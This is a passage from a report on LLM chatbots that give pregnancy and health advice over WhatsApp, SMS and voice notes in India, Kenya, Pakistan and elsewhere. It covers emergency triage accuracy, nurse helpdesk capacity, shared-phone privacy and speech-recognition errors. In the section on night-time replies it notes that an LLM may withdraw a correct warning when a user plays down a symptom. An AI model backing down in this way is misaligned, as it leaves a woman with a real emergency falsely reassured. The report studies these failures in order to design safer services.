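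A named source can also lead users to trust an answer more than they should. One of the Pakistani participants looked up a single chatbot answer on Google, found that it matched, and concluded that the rest would be correct too. If the LLM writes the source line, it can attach a real ministry's name to advice the ministry never gave. The operator's software should therefore add the line, based on the passage it retrieved, and leave it out when the answer did not come from the library.

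The nearest thing to an emergency button is WhatsApp's "Call on WhatsApp" button, which starts a call to the operator. Meta allows one per message, and the message cannot also contain reply buttons or a footer. The button turns grey after seven days unless the operator sets another period, up to 30 days. An operator who wants to ask "Is the bleeding heavy?" with reply buttons and also offer a call has to send two messages, which might arrive in the wrong order. The call also needs a data connection and someone to answer it.

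A help keyword works on any phone. When the user sends a word such as HELP, a fixed rule returns a template reply with the danger signs and a local number, without involving the LLM. Users will not remember the word unless they see it often, but reminders take up space in an SMS. "Urgent? Reply HELP" uses 18 characters, about a ninth of a single Latin-alphabet SMS. A reminder of the same length in Hindi would use about a quarter of a single Hindi SMS. The software also has to accept misspellings, since the Pakistani users wrote "shawar" for shower and "raches" for rashes.

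### Following up

After advising someone to go to a clinic, a service usually does not learn whether she went. Nena, the scripted Kenyan chatbot on sexual health, sent 1,119 referrals to a local clinic, and Djimeu Wouabe and colleagues report that they could not tell from the pilot whether anyone used the referrals. A service can send a follow-up message to ask whether she went, which also brings the warning back to the bottom of the thread.

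On WhatsApp, the timing of a follow-up depends on the 24-hour window for ordinary replies, which restarts each time the user writes. If a woman reports a severe headache at 9 p.m. on Monday, the service can send her ordinary messages until 9 p.m. on Tuesday. If it asks at 8 a.m. on Tuesday whether she has seen a nurse, and she answers ten minutes later, the window stays open until 8.10 a.m. on Wednesday. If she has not written again and the service waits until Wednesday to ask, it has to use a message that Meta has approved in advance.

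An operator should prepare follow-up messages and have them approved before launch, and users must have agreed to receive messages. Meta rates the quality of an operator's messages by how many users block, report or mute it, and advises against sending too many a day. A service that checks on everyone who mentions a headache may therefore lower its rating. Following up only the urgent cases is safer for the operator's account and takes less of the nurses' time.

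Late delivery can make a follow-up confusing. If a phone is switched off, WhatsApp keeps trying to deliver an ordinary message for 30 days, so "Go to the clinic today" could arrive three weeks late, when the pregnancy has reached a different stage. Including the date in the text makes clear which day is meant. For some kinds of approved message, the operator can also set a shorter delivery period.

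### Shared phones and privacy at home

Unlike an app that gives each person a login, WhatsApp and SMS identify only a phone number, so the service treats a mother and daughter who share a phone as the same user. If the mother is 30 weeks pregnant, the software may answer the daughter's question about stomach cramps as if the daughter were 30 weeks pregnant. Mixed histories also lead to LLM errors. In one SIM-UT simulation, the chatbot addressed a farmer as a new mother because the previous conversation had come from the same number.

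A typed PIN would be a poor substitute for a login, because it stays in the thread for the next person to read. The service can instead ask "Is this question about you?" at the start of each conversation and keep each person's answers separate. Users may still pass advice on to others. One Pakistani student asked the chatbot about a friend's period pain and, after checking with her sister, passed on its suggestion of ibuprofen. The friend took a tablet and felt better, but ibuprofen is unsuitable in later pregnancy, and the chatbot had no information about the friend beyond what the student typed.

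Most of the evidence on how women protect their privacy comes from that project, *Designing Around Stigma*. The researchers held six workshops with 30 students at a public women's college in a poor, conservative part of Lahore, then built the chatbot with an LLM and a library of answers from a gynaecologist. Seven students tried it for a week, then 13 women aged 18 to 22 used it for two weeks and exchanged 403 messages with it.

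In the workshops, students discussed cramps, pads, irregular periods and common myths. In private chats, women also asked about pregnancy, vaginal discharge, urinary infections and menopause. The groups differed and the chats lasted longer, so privacy may not fully explain the wider range of topics, but the interviews support it as a factor. One woman said that a patient who sees a doctor with her mother hesitates to ask questions. Families in the area often explain periods in terms of impurity, and several users valued being able to question those ideas without raising them at home.

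Six of the 13 women shared a phone, four with their mother and two with a sister. One archived the chat, one deleted each message as soon as she had read it and one deleted the chat when the study ended. The other three kept the messages because the only other user was a female relative. The researchers added no protection for shared phones beyond WhatsApp's options to archive and delete chats. Since every participant was a student and none reported sharing a phone with a husband, the study provides little evidence about women whose partners check their messages. The group was also small and unusually closely supervised. Two researchers and a doctor monitored the chats throughout and found no harmful replies.

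Most workshop participants avoided speaking to the AI, and one of the later users said she hesitated to say her problems aloud, so voice notes cannot replace text for private subjects. Two women feared their phone numbers might leak. One of them felt reassured only when the student who recruited her vouched for the service. Another said what she asked would depend on whether a man or a woman would read it. An operator can address that concern by truthfully stating in the first message who reads the conversations.

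Other chatbots collect or store less personal data. *Design Framework for Conversational Agent in Couple relationships* (2025), a review of chatbots for couples, notes that Nena prevented users from entering names or personal details and that ParentText, a parenting service, did not store sensitive answers. Most of the studies it reviewed did not mention privacy measures. Collecting less protects users if the operator's records leak, but it does not stop a relative from picking up the phone and reading the thread.

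The wording of messages matters most in protecting users from other people who may read their phones. A follow-up that reads "Has the bleeding stopped?" can reveal a miscarriage to whoever is holding the phone, while "Hello, how are you today? Reply 1 for better, 2 for worse" reveals much less. Reply buttons can also expose this information, because the label the user taps appears in the thread as her reply. A service that handles violence or abortion can ask whether it is safe to chat before it sends anything specific, unless the first message already describes an emergency.

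Advising users to delete messages protects them from relatives, but deleting the messages also removes the safety warnings. The woman who deleted each reply after reading it would have had no list of danger signs to return to a week later. A keyword that makes the service send the list again would let her delete the thread without losing the warnings, as long as she can remember the keyword and it looks innocent to anyone who sees it.

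## Recognising emergencies and handing over to a person

A help keyword is useful only to a woman who already suspects that something is wrong. *Technology in support of maternity* (Alramamneh, 2025) describes a woman, seven months pregnant, who had been losing a lot of blood for three days when the helpdesk of PROMPTS, the Kenyan SMS service, phoned her. She said she had thought it was normal. To help someone like her, a service has to recognise the emergency in an ordinary message and then either tell her to go to hospital or hand the conversation to a person.

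### How MATRI sorts a message

Jha and colleagues publish MATRI's triage rules step by step. The software first looks for fixed patterns of words. Six groups of patterns mark a message as an emergency: suicidal thoughts, domestic violence, heavy bleeding, seizures, chest pain or breathlessness, and signs of dangerously high blood pressure, such as a severe headache with disturbed vision. Four more trigger a same-day warning: breast infection, reduced movement of the baby, urinary infection with fever, and an infected wound. For example, "I am soaking two pads an hour" matches a bleeding pattern, so the software immediately treats it as an emergency.

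Many users are less explicit, and if no pattern matches, the software compares an English translation of the message with its descriptions of emergencies. MATRI's designers treat "I can't go on anymore" as an emergency, but it contains none of the suicide phrases they give as examples, so it would probably depend on this comparison. The published patterns are all in English, and the software applies them to the untranslated message. Unless the live service also has Hindi and Assamese patterns, most messages in those languages depend on the comparison and on the check that follows.

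The system replies to an emergency with one of three templates, for a mental-health crisis, domestic violence or a medical emergency. The first two include helpline numbers. All three contain only instructions, whereas a same-day template can be followed by an LLM answer, which may push the warning out of view on a small screen. The templates were only in English during the tests, and the team concluded that the live service needed them in local languages.

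Every message except an immediate emergency goes to the LLM, along with passages from the library. The LLM's instructions list ten emergency signs and require it to start its draft with a label, such as "same-day" or "pass". The software reads the label, removes it, and either sends the answer or replaces it with a template. This second check can raise the urgency of a message. For example, "My baby is not moving" matches a fixed pattern that calls for same-day care, but the LLM's instructions class no movement at all as an emergency, so the user should get the emergency template. A clinician who approved only one of the two lists would not know how the service handles that message.

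MATRI's overall recall of 88.5% comes from a test based on 150 patient profiles. Experts wrote the profiles and gave each a level of urgency, and the team turned them into messages in English, Hindi and Assamese. MATRI escalated 239 of the 270 cases that needed care, but these cases represent only 90 different situations, each in three languages. It also escalated 24 of the other 180 cases, a false alarm rate of 13.3%.

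MATRI's recall was 97% for immediate emergencies (131 of 135) and 80% for cases that needed care the same day (108 of 135), and was somewhat lower in Assamese than in English. The 97% includes 14 emergencies for which MATRI sent only a same-day warning, so it recognised the full urgency of 117 of the 135 (87%). The difference between the two warnings could be serious at 9 p.m., because a woman told to seek care today may decide to wait until morning.

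The second check produced 61% of the escalations, so the patterns and the comparison account for only 103. Even if all of those were correct, they would have caught only 38% of the 270 cases. Most of MATRI's recall therefore depends on the label that the LLM writes, and the switch to another LLM at launch could have changed how many emergencies the service misses without anyone editing a rule. An operator with a similar design should repeat the triage test whenever it changes the model.

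The experts' review of triage on real messages is a much weaker test. It covered only the 17 messages that had triggered a template, four of which were emergencies, so it could detect needless warnings but not missed emergencies.

### Rules that clinicians can edit

Noora Health first gave an LLM a list of danger signs and asked it to decide whether each message was an emergency. Jagga and colleagues tested this on 427 real messages, and the LLM caught only 56.5% of the 147 emergencies. The team then replaced the list with the rules its clinicians follow, which combine symptoms with each other and with the stage of pregnancy. With these rules, the same LLM caught 83.7%.

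In the version that went live in June 2026, the LLM picks out symptoms using a vocabulary in which clinicians have matched 745 everyday phrases to 184 symptoms. Ordinary software, rather than the LLM, then applies the clinicians' rules, initially 231 of them, to decide whether to flag the message as an emergency. This version flagged 81.0% of real emergencies, and 62.0% of the messages it flagged were real emergencies. Neither figure differs clearly from the results when the LLM applied the rules itself. Each message costs about 1.5 times as much, but staff can now trace a mistake to its cause.

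For example, the system missed a pregnant woman who reported a blood pressure of 167. The LLM had recognised severe high blood pressure, but the rule applied only to women enrolled as high-risk, and she was in a general programme. Clinicians could fix that by widening the rule. In another case, a woman asked what to do about swelling on an unborn baby's lungs, and the LLM recorded that she herself had difficulty breathing. The LLM had misread her message, and the technical team had to correct the fault. Clinicians have added 48 rules since launch without having to change the LLM's instructions.

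A missed emergency also has different consequences in the two services. Noora Health's software only advises its nurses, so a person still reads any message it wrongly marks as routine, though perhaps hours later. MATRI would answer the same message with the LLM, and the user might never ask again.

Clinicians have to write most of these rules themselves because the standard tools assume that someone can examine the patient. *KinyaMed* (2026), a project on medical AI in Kinyarwanda, had planned to base its triage on the World Health Organization's emergency manual for children. That manual relies on signs that a health worker looks for in a child who has arrived at hospital, and its 83 pages never mention phones or SMS. Telephone triage protocols are a closer starting point, but a nurse on the phone can ask for information that a single text leaves out.

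Software that can label a message "insufficient information" needs a rule for what happens next. *Script Gap* tested four leading LLMs of 2025 on real messages to an Indian maternal-health service. The models recognised about two-thirds of emergencies and labelled another 12% to 19% "insufficient information", depending on the script the message was written in. If the service replies to messages with this label by giving general advice, it misses those emergencies.

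In the study, sending only the unclear messages through a second, more careful reading raised GPT-4o's recall for messages in Roman letters from 64.3% to 69.3%. Giving every message the more careful reading lowered recall to 51.7%. A service can treat unclear messages in a similar way by asking one short question about the possible danger sign and passing the message to a nurse if the user doesn't reply.

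### Why rare emergencies produce so many false alarms

Suppose a service receives 15,000 messages a day, as PROMPTS does, and 1% of them (150) are real emergencies. At MATRI's error rates, the software would catch about 133 of these and miss 17. It would also raise a false alarm on 13.3% of the other 14,850 messages, or about 1,980. Only 133 of the 2,113 flagged messages would be real emergencies, a precision of about 6%. Precision was 91% in MATRI's test, where six in ten cases needed care, and it would fall here because emergencies are much rarer.

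| Share of messages that are emergencies | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, as in MATRI's test | 7,967 | 1,033 | 800 | 91% |
| 15% | 1,992 | 258 | 1,700 | 54% |
| 5% | 664 | 86 | 1,900 | 26% |
| 2.5% | 332 | 43 | 1,950 | 15% |
| 1% | 133 | 17 | 1,980 | 6% |

The share of messages that are true emergencies varies between services and depends on what clinicians count as an emergency. Jacaranda Health, which runs PROMPTS, said in a podcast interview with the software company Dimagi that two or three in every hundred questions are urgent. At Noora Health, at least 15% of all messages were emergencies, based on the software's flags that nurses accepted. Its clinicians use a broad definition, and many of its users have high-risk pregnancies or newborns who have needed special care.

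The table probably exaggerates the number of false alarms, because test messages tend to be harder to classify than everyday questions about, for example, avocados or clinic appointments. Noora Health's software wrongly flagged about 26% of the non-emergencies in its test. In live use it flagged only 18.7% of all messages, including real emergencies, so the test must have contained a far larger share of borderline cases than everyday use does.

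Figures from live use can also overstate a system's performance. Noora Health's nurses marked 17.8% of flagged messages as false alarms, which implies a precision of 82%, compared with 62% in the test. But Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses can make mistakes when they correct labels under time pressure, and the team is only now setting up a check on the nurses' corrections. A nurse who is unsure may well leave the flag in place, so some false alarms may go uncounted.

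An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a flag, but the software will then miss more emergencies. If 1% of messages are emergencies, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 13.3% to 0.9% for half of the flagged messages to be emergencies. It may be more practical to treat the warning and the phone call separately. The software can send the warning template to everyone it flags, ask one question about severity, and put the women whose answers confirm the danger at the top of the nurses' list. A woman who doesn't answer should stay on the list, since she may be too ill to type.

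Sending the template widely can still cause unnecessary hospital trips. If one in five of the 1,980 women with false alarms travelled to hospital, there would be 396 such trips a day, about three for every real emergency the service caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on how far the women travel and how full the clinics are, so the operator should decide with the local health authority.

### The PROMPTS helpdesk

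PROMPTS puts messages it flags as possibly urgent in a separate queue. The nurse who picks up a case can read the woman's earlier questions and phone her, according to NPR. Eighteen nurses cover the service day and night, monitor the system and audit the AI's answers. When Alramamneh visited, the team had 13 members, including nutritionists, and the software scheduled the calls automatically. One support worker's most frequent alerts were for bleeding, reduced movement of the baby, and fever or jaundice in infants.

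PROMPTS flags about 7% of its 15,000 daily questions, or about 1,050 a day. If each of the 18 nurses works five eight-hour shifts a week, the team has 720 hours a week, or about 103 hours a day, which leaves just under six minutes for each flagged case.

Those six minutes have to cover reading the history, dialling, waiting for an answer, talking, and writing a note. The estimate also assumes that nurses take no breaks and do no other work. If half their time goes on audits, breaks and less urgent questions, about three minutes remain. If a proper call takes 15 minutes from start to finish, the service would need 46 nurses to phone everyone it flags. So calls may be very short, some flagged women may get only a text, or the queue may grow at busy times. Vatsa and colleagues report that staff responded to high-priority messages within a minute at the time of the PROMPTS trial, which would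 be feasible only if the team dealt with the most urgent cases first.

The nurses' workload also depends on how many ordinary questions reach them. Early on, staff reviewed every reply the software suggested, according to Gavi, the vaccine alliance. Later accounts put the share of questions the software answered alone at between 20%, in the Dimagi interview, and about 86%, at the time of the trial. Hamilton's *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, an article for the Rockefeller Foundation, which helps fund the service, reports 70%, with about a dozen nurses handling the rest. If the present team still answered 30% of all questions, it would have less than a minute and a half for each question.

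The queue can only help women whose messages are placed in it. IDRC, a Canadian public agency, has funded PROMPTS. Its *Scaling up health-care access for pregnant women and mothers using artificial intelligence* describes Veronica Kavindu, who had headaches, swollen legs and abdominal cramps in her last trimester. PROMPTS advised her to drink more water, raise her legs and visit a health centre if she started bleeding. IDRC presents this as a success, and Kavindu was grateful to learn that dehydration could cause such symptoms.

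But headaches and swelling late in pregnancy can also be signs of pre-eclampsia, a life-threatening condition that involves high blood pressure and may cause no bleeding. Each of her symptoms is common on its own, so rules need to consider combinations of symptoms. Someone from PROMPTS later phoned to ask how she was. A safer reply to her first message would have advised her to get her blood pressure checked that day.

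Her case also shows the weakness of relying on users to report bad answers. In 2025 Jacaranda estimated that its software still made errors in 30% of cases. A person took over if the woman was not satisfied, but a woman whom the service has wrongly reassured usually is satisfied. Jacaranda's technology director told Hamilton that the software classified the type and urgency of questions with 90% to 93% accuracy, but accuracy is a poor measure of missed emergencies when only about 7% of messages are urgent.

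### Nights, missed calls and closed clinics

Keeping one nurse on duty at all times takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 full-time jobs of 40 hours, before allowing for holidays and sickness. At that rate, a team of 18 nurses can keep an average of about four on duty. A small charity may be unable to pay for even one nurse on duty around the clock. ASHABot, the Indian chatbot for community health workers, relies on nurse-midwives who already have full-time jobs, and none of them sent an answer after 5 p.m. during the 107 days that Ramjee and colleagues studied.

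Jacaranda has used automation to fill this gap. Its directors told Dimagi that they focused automated replies on danger signs because a woman with an urgent question in the middle of the night could not wait for staff. The software replied if its confidence about the subject was above 90%. It then asked whether the reply had answered her question, and moved her to the top of the staff's list if she said no.

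An immediate template reply is better than no reply until morning, but the follow-up question measures satisfaction, and a woman can be satisfied with an answer and still stay at home. Asking "Are you on your way to hospital?" would identify the women who need a call. A template also stays the same if she writes back that the pain is not so bad, whereas an LLM may withdraw a correct warning when the user plays down the symptom (de-escalation).

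If no nurse is available at night, the template should state this and give a number that somebody answers. Malawi's national health hotline, for example, has 22 trained health workers and is open 24 hours a day, according to African Arguments' *I did it all on a phone*. An operator in a country with such a hotline can refer night cases to it, provided the hotline has agreed and someone regularly rings the number to check that it is answered.

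Some women will not answer the nurse's call, as the phone may be off, out of signal, or with a husband at work. The service should send the template before the nurse calls, so that a missed call does not leave the woman without instructions. It also needs a rule for when to call again and whom to contact next, ideally a relative or health worker she named when she enrolled. If 30% of 1,050 women missed the first call and each further attempt took two minutes, calling them all once more would take ten and a half hours a day, about a tenth of the nurses' time.

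Even a woman who gets the warning in time may have no way to act on it. Veronicah Nyiva had a severe headache, fever and bleeding after giving birth, and the nearest hospital was two hours away by public transport. She hesitated, partly because she was unsure whether her symptoms were serious. Hamilton reports that PROMPTS advised her to go and that a nurse phoned afterwards to check that she had been treated. The same advice would have been much harder to follow at 2 a.m., with no buses running.

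In Makueni County, the rainy season can cut off homes for a week or two, and the whole county has four gynaecologists. Jacaranda has not yet taken PROMPTS to Kenya's large northern counties, partly because they have too few health facilities to send women to, which is a sound reason to hold back. The PROMPTS trial found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs, and distance and cost may partly explain this.

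An operator can deal with some of these obstacles in advance. It can keep a list of facilities with their opening hours, phone numbers and the emergencies they can treat, so that the nurse or the template does not send a bleeding woman to a clinic that closed at 5 p.m. It can also arrange transport. Jacaranda Health's *Faith's Story* describes how a team from the emergency dispatcher Rescue.co took a pregnant woman in Kakamega County to hospital after she reported bleeding.

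*Designing and Implementing an Innovative SMS-based alert system (RapidSMS-MCH) to monitor pregnancy* describes an earlier SMS system for community health workers in Rwanda that included emergency transport. When a health worker reported a danger sign, the software simultaneously sent the nearest ambulance driver and the manager of the health facility the village name and the health worker's phone number. False alarms were probably less common than if software had sent ambulances on the basis of a single text, because a health worker had already spoken to the woman. When users send messages directly, it makes sense for a nurse to confirm the emergency before a driver sets off, unless nobody can reach the woman.

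### When the person doesn't catch the mistake

A person in the loop, which operators often cite to reassure funders, can be of little help if that person is busy. The ASHABot chatbot replied "I don't know" to 264 clinical questions, and it could send the health worker an answer later only if at least three nurse-midwives agreed on one. The nurse-midwives accepted 1,491 of 6,915 requests to answer a question and reached agreement on only 19 questions. The agreed answers took about 59 hours on average to arrive, by which time the health worker had usually found one elsewhere.

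In interviews, the nurse-midwives gave Ramjee and colleagues several reasons. The work was unpaid and added to their jobs, and some questions seemed too basic. Some nurse-midwives feared that a wrong answer, or admitting they did not know, would count against them. Many questions lacked details, such as whether a dose was for a mother or a newborn, and the nurse-midwives could not ask for them through the chatbot. The chatbot also sent the same thanks whatever they wrote, so they never learned whether their answers were right. Paid time on a rota would address the workload, and letting the nurse talk to the person who asked, as PROMPTS does, would address the missing details.

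The health workers came to trust the chatbot more, although their training had warned them that it could be wrong. At first they tested it with questions whose answers they knew, then they checked it less and less. If the chatbot and a nurse-midwife disagreed, the health workers were more inclined to believe the chatbot, partly because its welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry.

One health worker had mixed up the vaccines for two babies of different ages in a crowded session. She asked ASHABot, which told her that the babies could have the missed vaccines the following month. She was relieved, and told the researchers that she would otherwise have visited both homes repeatedly to check on the babies. The advice about timing may have been correct, but it replaced those visits, and supervisors would not have learned of the mistake from the chat because the study kept conversations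 private from them. Operators of such services could add a rule that hands the conversation to a person when a user reports a medication or vaccine error.

People can also reject correct advice. The chatbot told the study's most active user to take iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach. She believed they should be taken at night after food, and her nurse-midwife agreed. The researchers judged the chatbot's advice correct.

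*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often clinicians in Kenya let harmful AI advice through. An LLM made suggestions to clinicians inside the patient record at 16 primary care clinics between July and September 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinician's final notes.

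The same review found that 99% of the LLM's guidance on managing patients agreed with local guidelines, so agreement with guidelines did not rule out harm. In 62% of visits, clinicians left their notes unchanged after seeing the LLM's suggestions. The tool also had benefits. In 118 visits (8.0%), it led to the complete removal of a risk present in the clinician's first notes. Because the physicians were judging records, the study does not establish how many patients were harmed.

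Other research on the same clinics' AI tool is more favourable. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits and found that those with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. A later randomised trial with more than 9,600 patients found that the tool improved clinicians' decisions, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. But the medical news site ReachMD reports no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Clinicians with AI may well make better decisions on average and still pass on some of its harmful suggestions.

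A helpdesk nurse is in a weaker position than those clinicians, who had the patient in front of them. She has a few lines of text, a few minutes, and perhaps a confident-sounding draft reply. The operator can measure how well nurses catch errors by adding invented cases with known mistakes to a practice queue, including emergencies the software has marked as routine, and counting how many the nurses correct at their normal working speed.

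## Serving people who read little

A message telling a woman to go to hospital protects her only if she can understand it. More than half of the women in the poorest fifth of Indian households cannot read at all, according to a national survey cited in *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026). Many operators offer voice notes so that these users don't have to read or type, but users may still struggle with the phone itself, or with medical and farming terms and quantities.

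| Difficulty | Effect on the question | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | Very short, typed by someone else, or never sent | Unread, or retold by whoever reads it out |
| Using the phone | Voice note cut off, or never sent | Reply unnoticed, or hard to find and replay |
| Terms and quantities | Vague about the symptom, medicine or amount | Heard correctly but acted on wrongly |

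In Uganda, women who could not read the texts from a maternal health programme took them to village health workers, according to *Multistakeholder Perspectives on Maternal Text Messaging Intervention in Uganda*. A health worker can explain a message but can also leave part of it out, and the service would record the message as delivered either way.

People who already use WhatsApp may still need training to use a chatbot. In *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025), a developer recalls that the ASHABot team in India assumed its health workers needed no training because they already used the app, but later found that they needed it. In *Dialing into health*, a survey of rural women in Uttar Pradesh, 27.5% named lack of knowledge as a barrier to using a phone for health information, while only 0.8% named the cost of data.

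The third difficulty can persist without the other two. *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026) describes a four-day test with people who were comfortable with phones but knew little about health. They wore a sensor and discussed its readings with an LLM over WhatsApp. Their average rating for access to their health data rose from 2.15 to 4.00, but their average rating for understanding it rose only from 3.05 to 3.60.

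### How errors add up in a voice note

When a user sends a voice note, speech recognition turns it into text, an LLM writes an answer, and synthetic speech reads the answer aloud. Suppose the speech recognition preserves the meaning of 90% of recordings, the LLM answers 95% of those correctly, and the synthetic voice reads 95% of the correct answers clearly. Out of 1,000 voice notes, speech recognition would lose the meaning of 100, the LLM would answer 45 of the rest incorrectly, and the synthetic voice would garble about 43 correct answers, so about 81% of users would hear a correct answer. An operator that tested only typed questions would report 95% accuracy. If one user in ten then misunderstood a clear answer, about 73% would end up with the right advice.

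This multiplication is only a first estimate, because a later stage can correct an earlier mistake or make it worse. FormBharo, a voice agent that Dalmia and colleagues are piloting with the Indian charity ARMMAN, shows both effects. Low-income mothers phone it, and it fills in an enrolment form from their spoken answers. An LLM picks out each answer, and ordinary software checks it. The team tested the system on 960 simulated calls assembled from recordings by five Hindi-speaking women.

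With perfect transcripts, most of the 11 LLMs filled in nearly every field correctly. With transcripts from speech recognition software, median accuracy fell by 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on the software. One LLM lost 41 points when paired with the software that worked best for the others. Gemini 3 Flash made mistakes in about 4% of turns on perfect transcripts, but all of them were numbers in the wrong format, and the checking software corrected every one. An operator therefore has to test the whole chain with real recordings. The test calls were easier than real ones because the speakers read scripted, well-formed answers.

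Synthetic speech has had less testing. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (Moore, Asare and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2026 test in which 50 people in Ghana tried KasaHealth, a voice app on adolescent health. Only 58% rated its synthetic speech good or excellent, compared with 70% for its transcripts, and the Twi voice stretched some vowels unnaturally. Users gave a thumbs-up to all 26 health answers they rated in the app, but this does not show that the answers were medically correct.

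An operator can have a native speaker record the template replies for danger signs, so that the most important messages don't rely on synthetic speech. Users with basic phones can hear the same recordings in a phone call. Kilkari, an Indian maternal health service, has reached more than 10 million subscribers with prerecorded calls.

### Which speech recognition errors change the meaning

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The table gives the best result for each language in three tests from 2026. Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji (2026), in *AfriVox-v2*, tested unscripted speech in African languages. Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi (2026), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts*, used 10,934 voice questions sent to Farmer.Chat,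 the farming service run by their employer, Digital Green. *WaxalNet* (2026) covers spontaneous speech in 19 African languages.

| Language | Lowest word error rate | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 6.6% | Awobade and colleagues |
| Swahili | 7.1% | Awobade and colleagues |
| Hindi | 16.2% | Chandrashekar and colleagues |
| Oromo | 20.7% | *WaxalNet* |
| Hausa | 26.9% | Awobade and colleagues |
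| Yoruba | 27.1% | Awobade and colleagues |
| Telugu | 33.2% | Chandrashekar and colleagues |
| Odia | 35.1% | Chandrashekar and colleagues |
| Ikposo | 69.2% | *WaxalNet* |

The system that did best in Kinyarwanda, Swahili and Yoruba comes from Intron Health, where Awobade and colleagues work.

Results for a single language can also differ widely between tests. The lowest error rate for Ewe in WaxalNet was 29%, from a model trained on recordings from the same collection. Moore and colleagues trained a small model on Bible readings and tested it on speech about young people's health. Its error rate was 65% in Ewe, 88% in Dagbani and 95% in Twi. Published figures are therefore a poor substitute for testing a model on an operator's own voice notes.

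Word error rate also treats all mistakes as equal. In the five-word Hindi message "bachcha move nahi kar raha" ("the baby is not moving"), the error rate is 20% whether the software misspells "bachcha" or drops "nahi" ("not"). The misspelling doesn't change the meaning, but without "nahi" the message means that the baby is moving.

The Farmer.Chat recordings contain both kinds of error. Systems often wrote "makai" for "makka", but both words mean maize. They also transcribed "gehun" (wheat) as "gaon" (village), "dava" (medicine or pesticide) as "dabav" (pressure), and "ekad" (acre) as "ek" (one). Chandrashekar and colleagues devised a second measure that gives crop and pest names up to four times the weight of ordinary words. Google's system had the lowest ordinary error rate in Hindi but ranked fifth on this measure. The measure's word list covers farming, so a lost "not" would presumably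 still count as an ordinary mistake.

They also had an LLM grade whether each transcript was good enough to answer the farmer's question. It rated 37% of Hindi transcripts, 27% of Telugu ones and 50% of Odia ones as poor or unusable. Hindi did worse than Telugu despite having half its word error rate. Nobody checked the grades against experts' judgements, but if they are roughly right, the assumption that 90% of recordings are transcribed well enough is too generous. At 63%, the rate for Hindi, the three-stage chain would deliver a correct answer 57% of the time.

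If software transcribes a spoken question wrongly, the AI can give a fluent answer to a different question. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,001 Telugu quiz questions, each given as text and as speech. Speech made the answer worse for 21.2% of questions and better for 13.1%. In a separate test with transcripts, the software transcribed the word for ringworm wrongly in "What causes ringworm?", and Gemini answered "heat" instead of "fungus". A user who hears only the answer can't tell that the transcript was wrong.

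Numbers need particular care. The best system in the AfriVox-v2 test had a word error rate of 20.3% in sentences containing a number, compared with 16.1% in speech about health. Those rates cover every word, so they do not show how often the number itself was wrong. FormBharo's software rejects phone numbers without ten digits and birth dates in the future. An advice service could similarly reject a pregnancy of 50 weeks, but this would not catch "thirteen" misheard as "thirty". Repeating the number back to the user, as a service can do with the pregnancy week, is the better safeguard.

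Asking an LLM to correct the transcript is riskier. In *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025), LLM correction fixed about two-thirds of the small spelling errors in medical terms, but on one set of recordings it also inserted 12 more wrong words in the names of medicines.

Background noise is easier to deal with. Other people talking was the most common sound problem in the Farmer.Chat recordings. Keeping only the main speaker's words cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate in Hindi from 53.5% to 18.5%.

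Speech recognition makes more errors for some groups of speakers than others. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025), a test on clinical conversations in Indian languages, links less education to higher error rates. *Vimarsha* (2026) found that error rates with Google's Gemini Pro differed by more than five points between people with no schooling and graduates, but differed little with the other systems. Location mattered more. In the Indian state of Karnataka, the error rate was 18.2% in Hassan district and 54.9% in Koppal.

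*Recognizing Every Voice* (Joshi, George and colleagues, 2025) explains that rural women are hard to include in training data because social barriers limit recording. The team used 25 to 30 seconds of speech from each of about 100 rural Bhojpuri-speaking women to generate artificial speech, which lowered the error rate by 4.7 points. Recording a small number of women may therefore be worthwhile even for an operator that cannot collect hundreds of hours of speech.

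### Who the existing users are

Farmer.Chat accepts voice notes and photographs so that people who cannot read can use it. But its Kenyan users are mostly well educated, according to 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), a phone survey of 450 of them. Of respondents, 51% had been to university or polytechnic, 36% had stopped at secondary school, 12% had stopped at primary school, and 1% had no schooling. Only 28% were women. When asked which features were most useful, 80% chose typed search and 19% chose voice search.

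These figures cover only the 19% of people who responded to the phone survey. Farmers with little schooling may have been less likely to use the service, answer an unknown number or agree to a 40-minute interview. Only four or five of the 450 respondents (1%) had never been to school, so the survey gives almost no information about such users.

Safety results based on existing users have the same gap. Suppose 5% of users with secondary education or more misunderstand an instruction, but 25% of those with less schooling do. With the mix in the survey, 7.6% of all users would misunderstand it. If the operator expanded to a district where 60% of users had primary schooling or less, 17% would misunderstand it, even with the same software. Complaints might not reveal the difference, because people who misunderstand an instruction may not realise it.

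How an operator recruits users affects who they are. In the Kenyan survey, 42% of women had first heard of Farmer.Chat through training, compared with 15% of men, while 32% of men and 6% of women had found it on social media. Advertising on Facebook is cheaper than holding village meetings, but it tends to attract people who already read and use a smartphone confidently. An operator that wants to know whether its service is safe for everyone should report its results by schooling and sex, and recruit some testers through clinics or women's groups.

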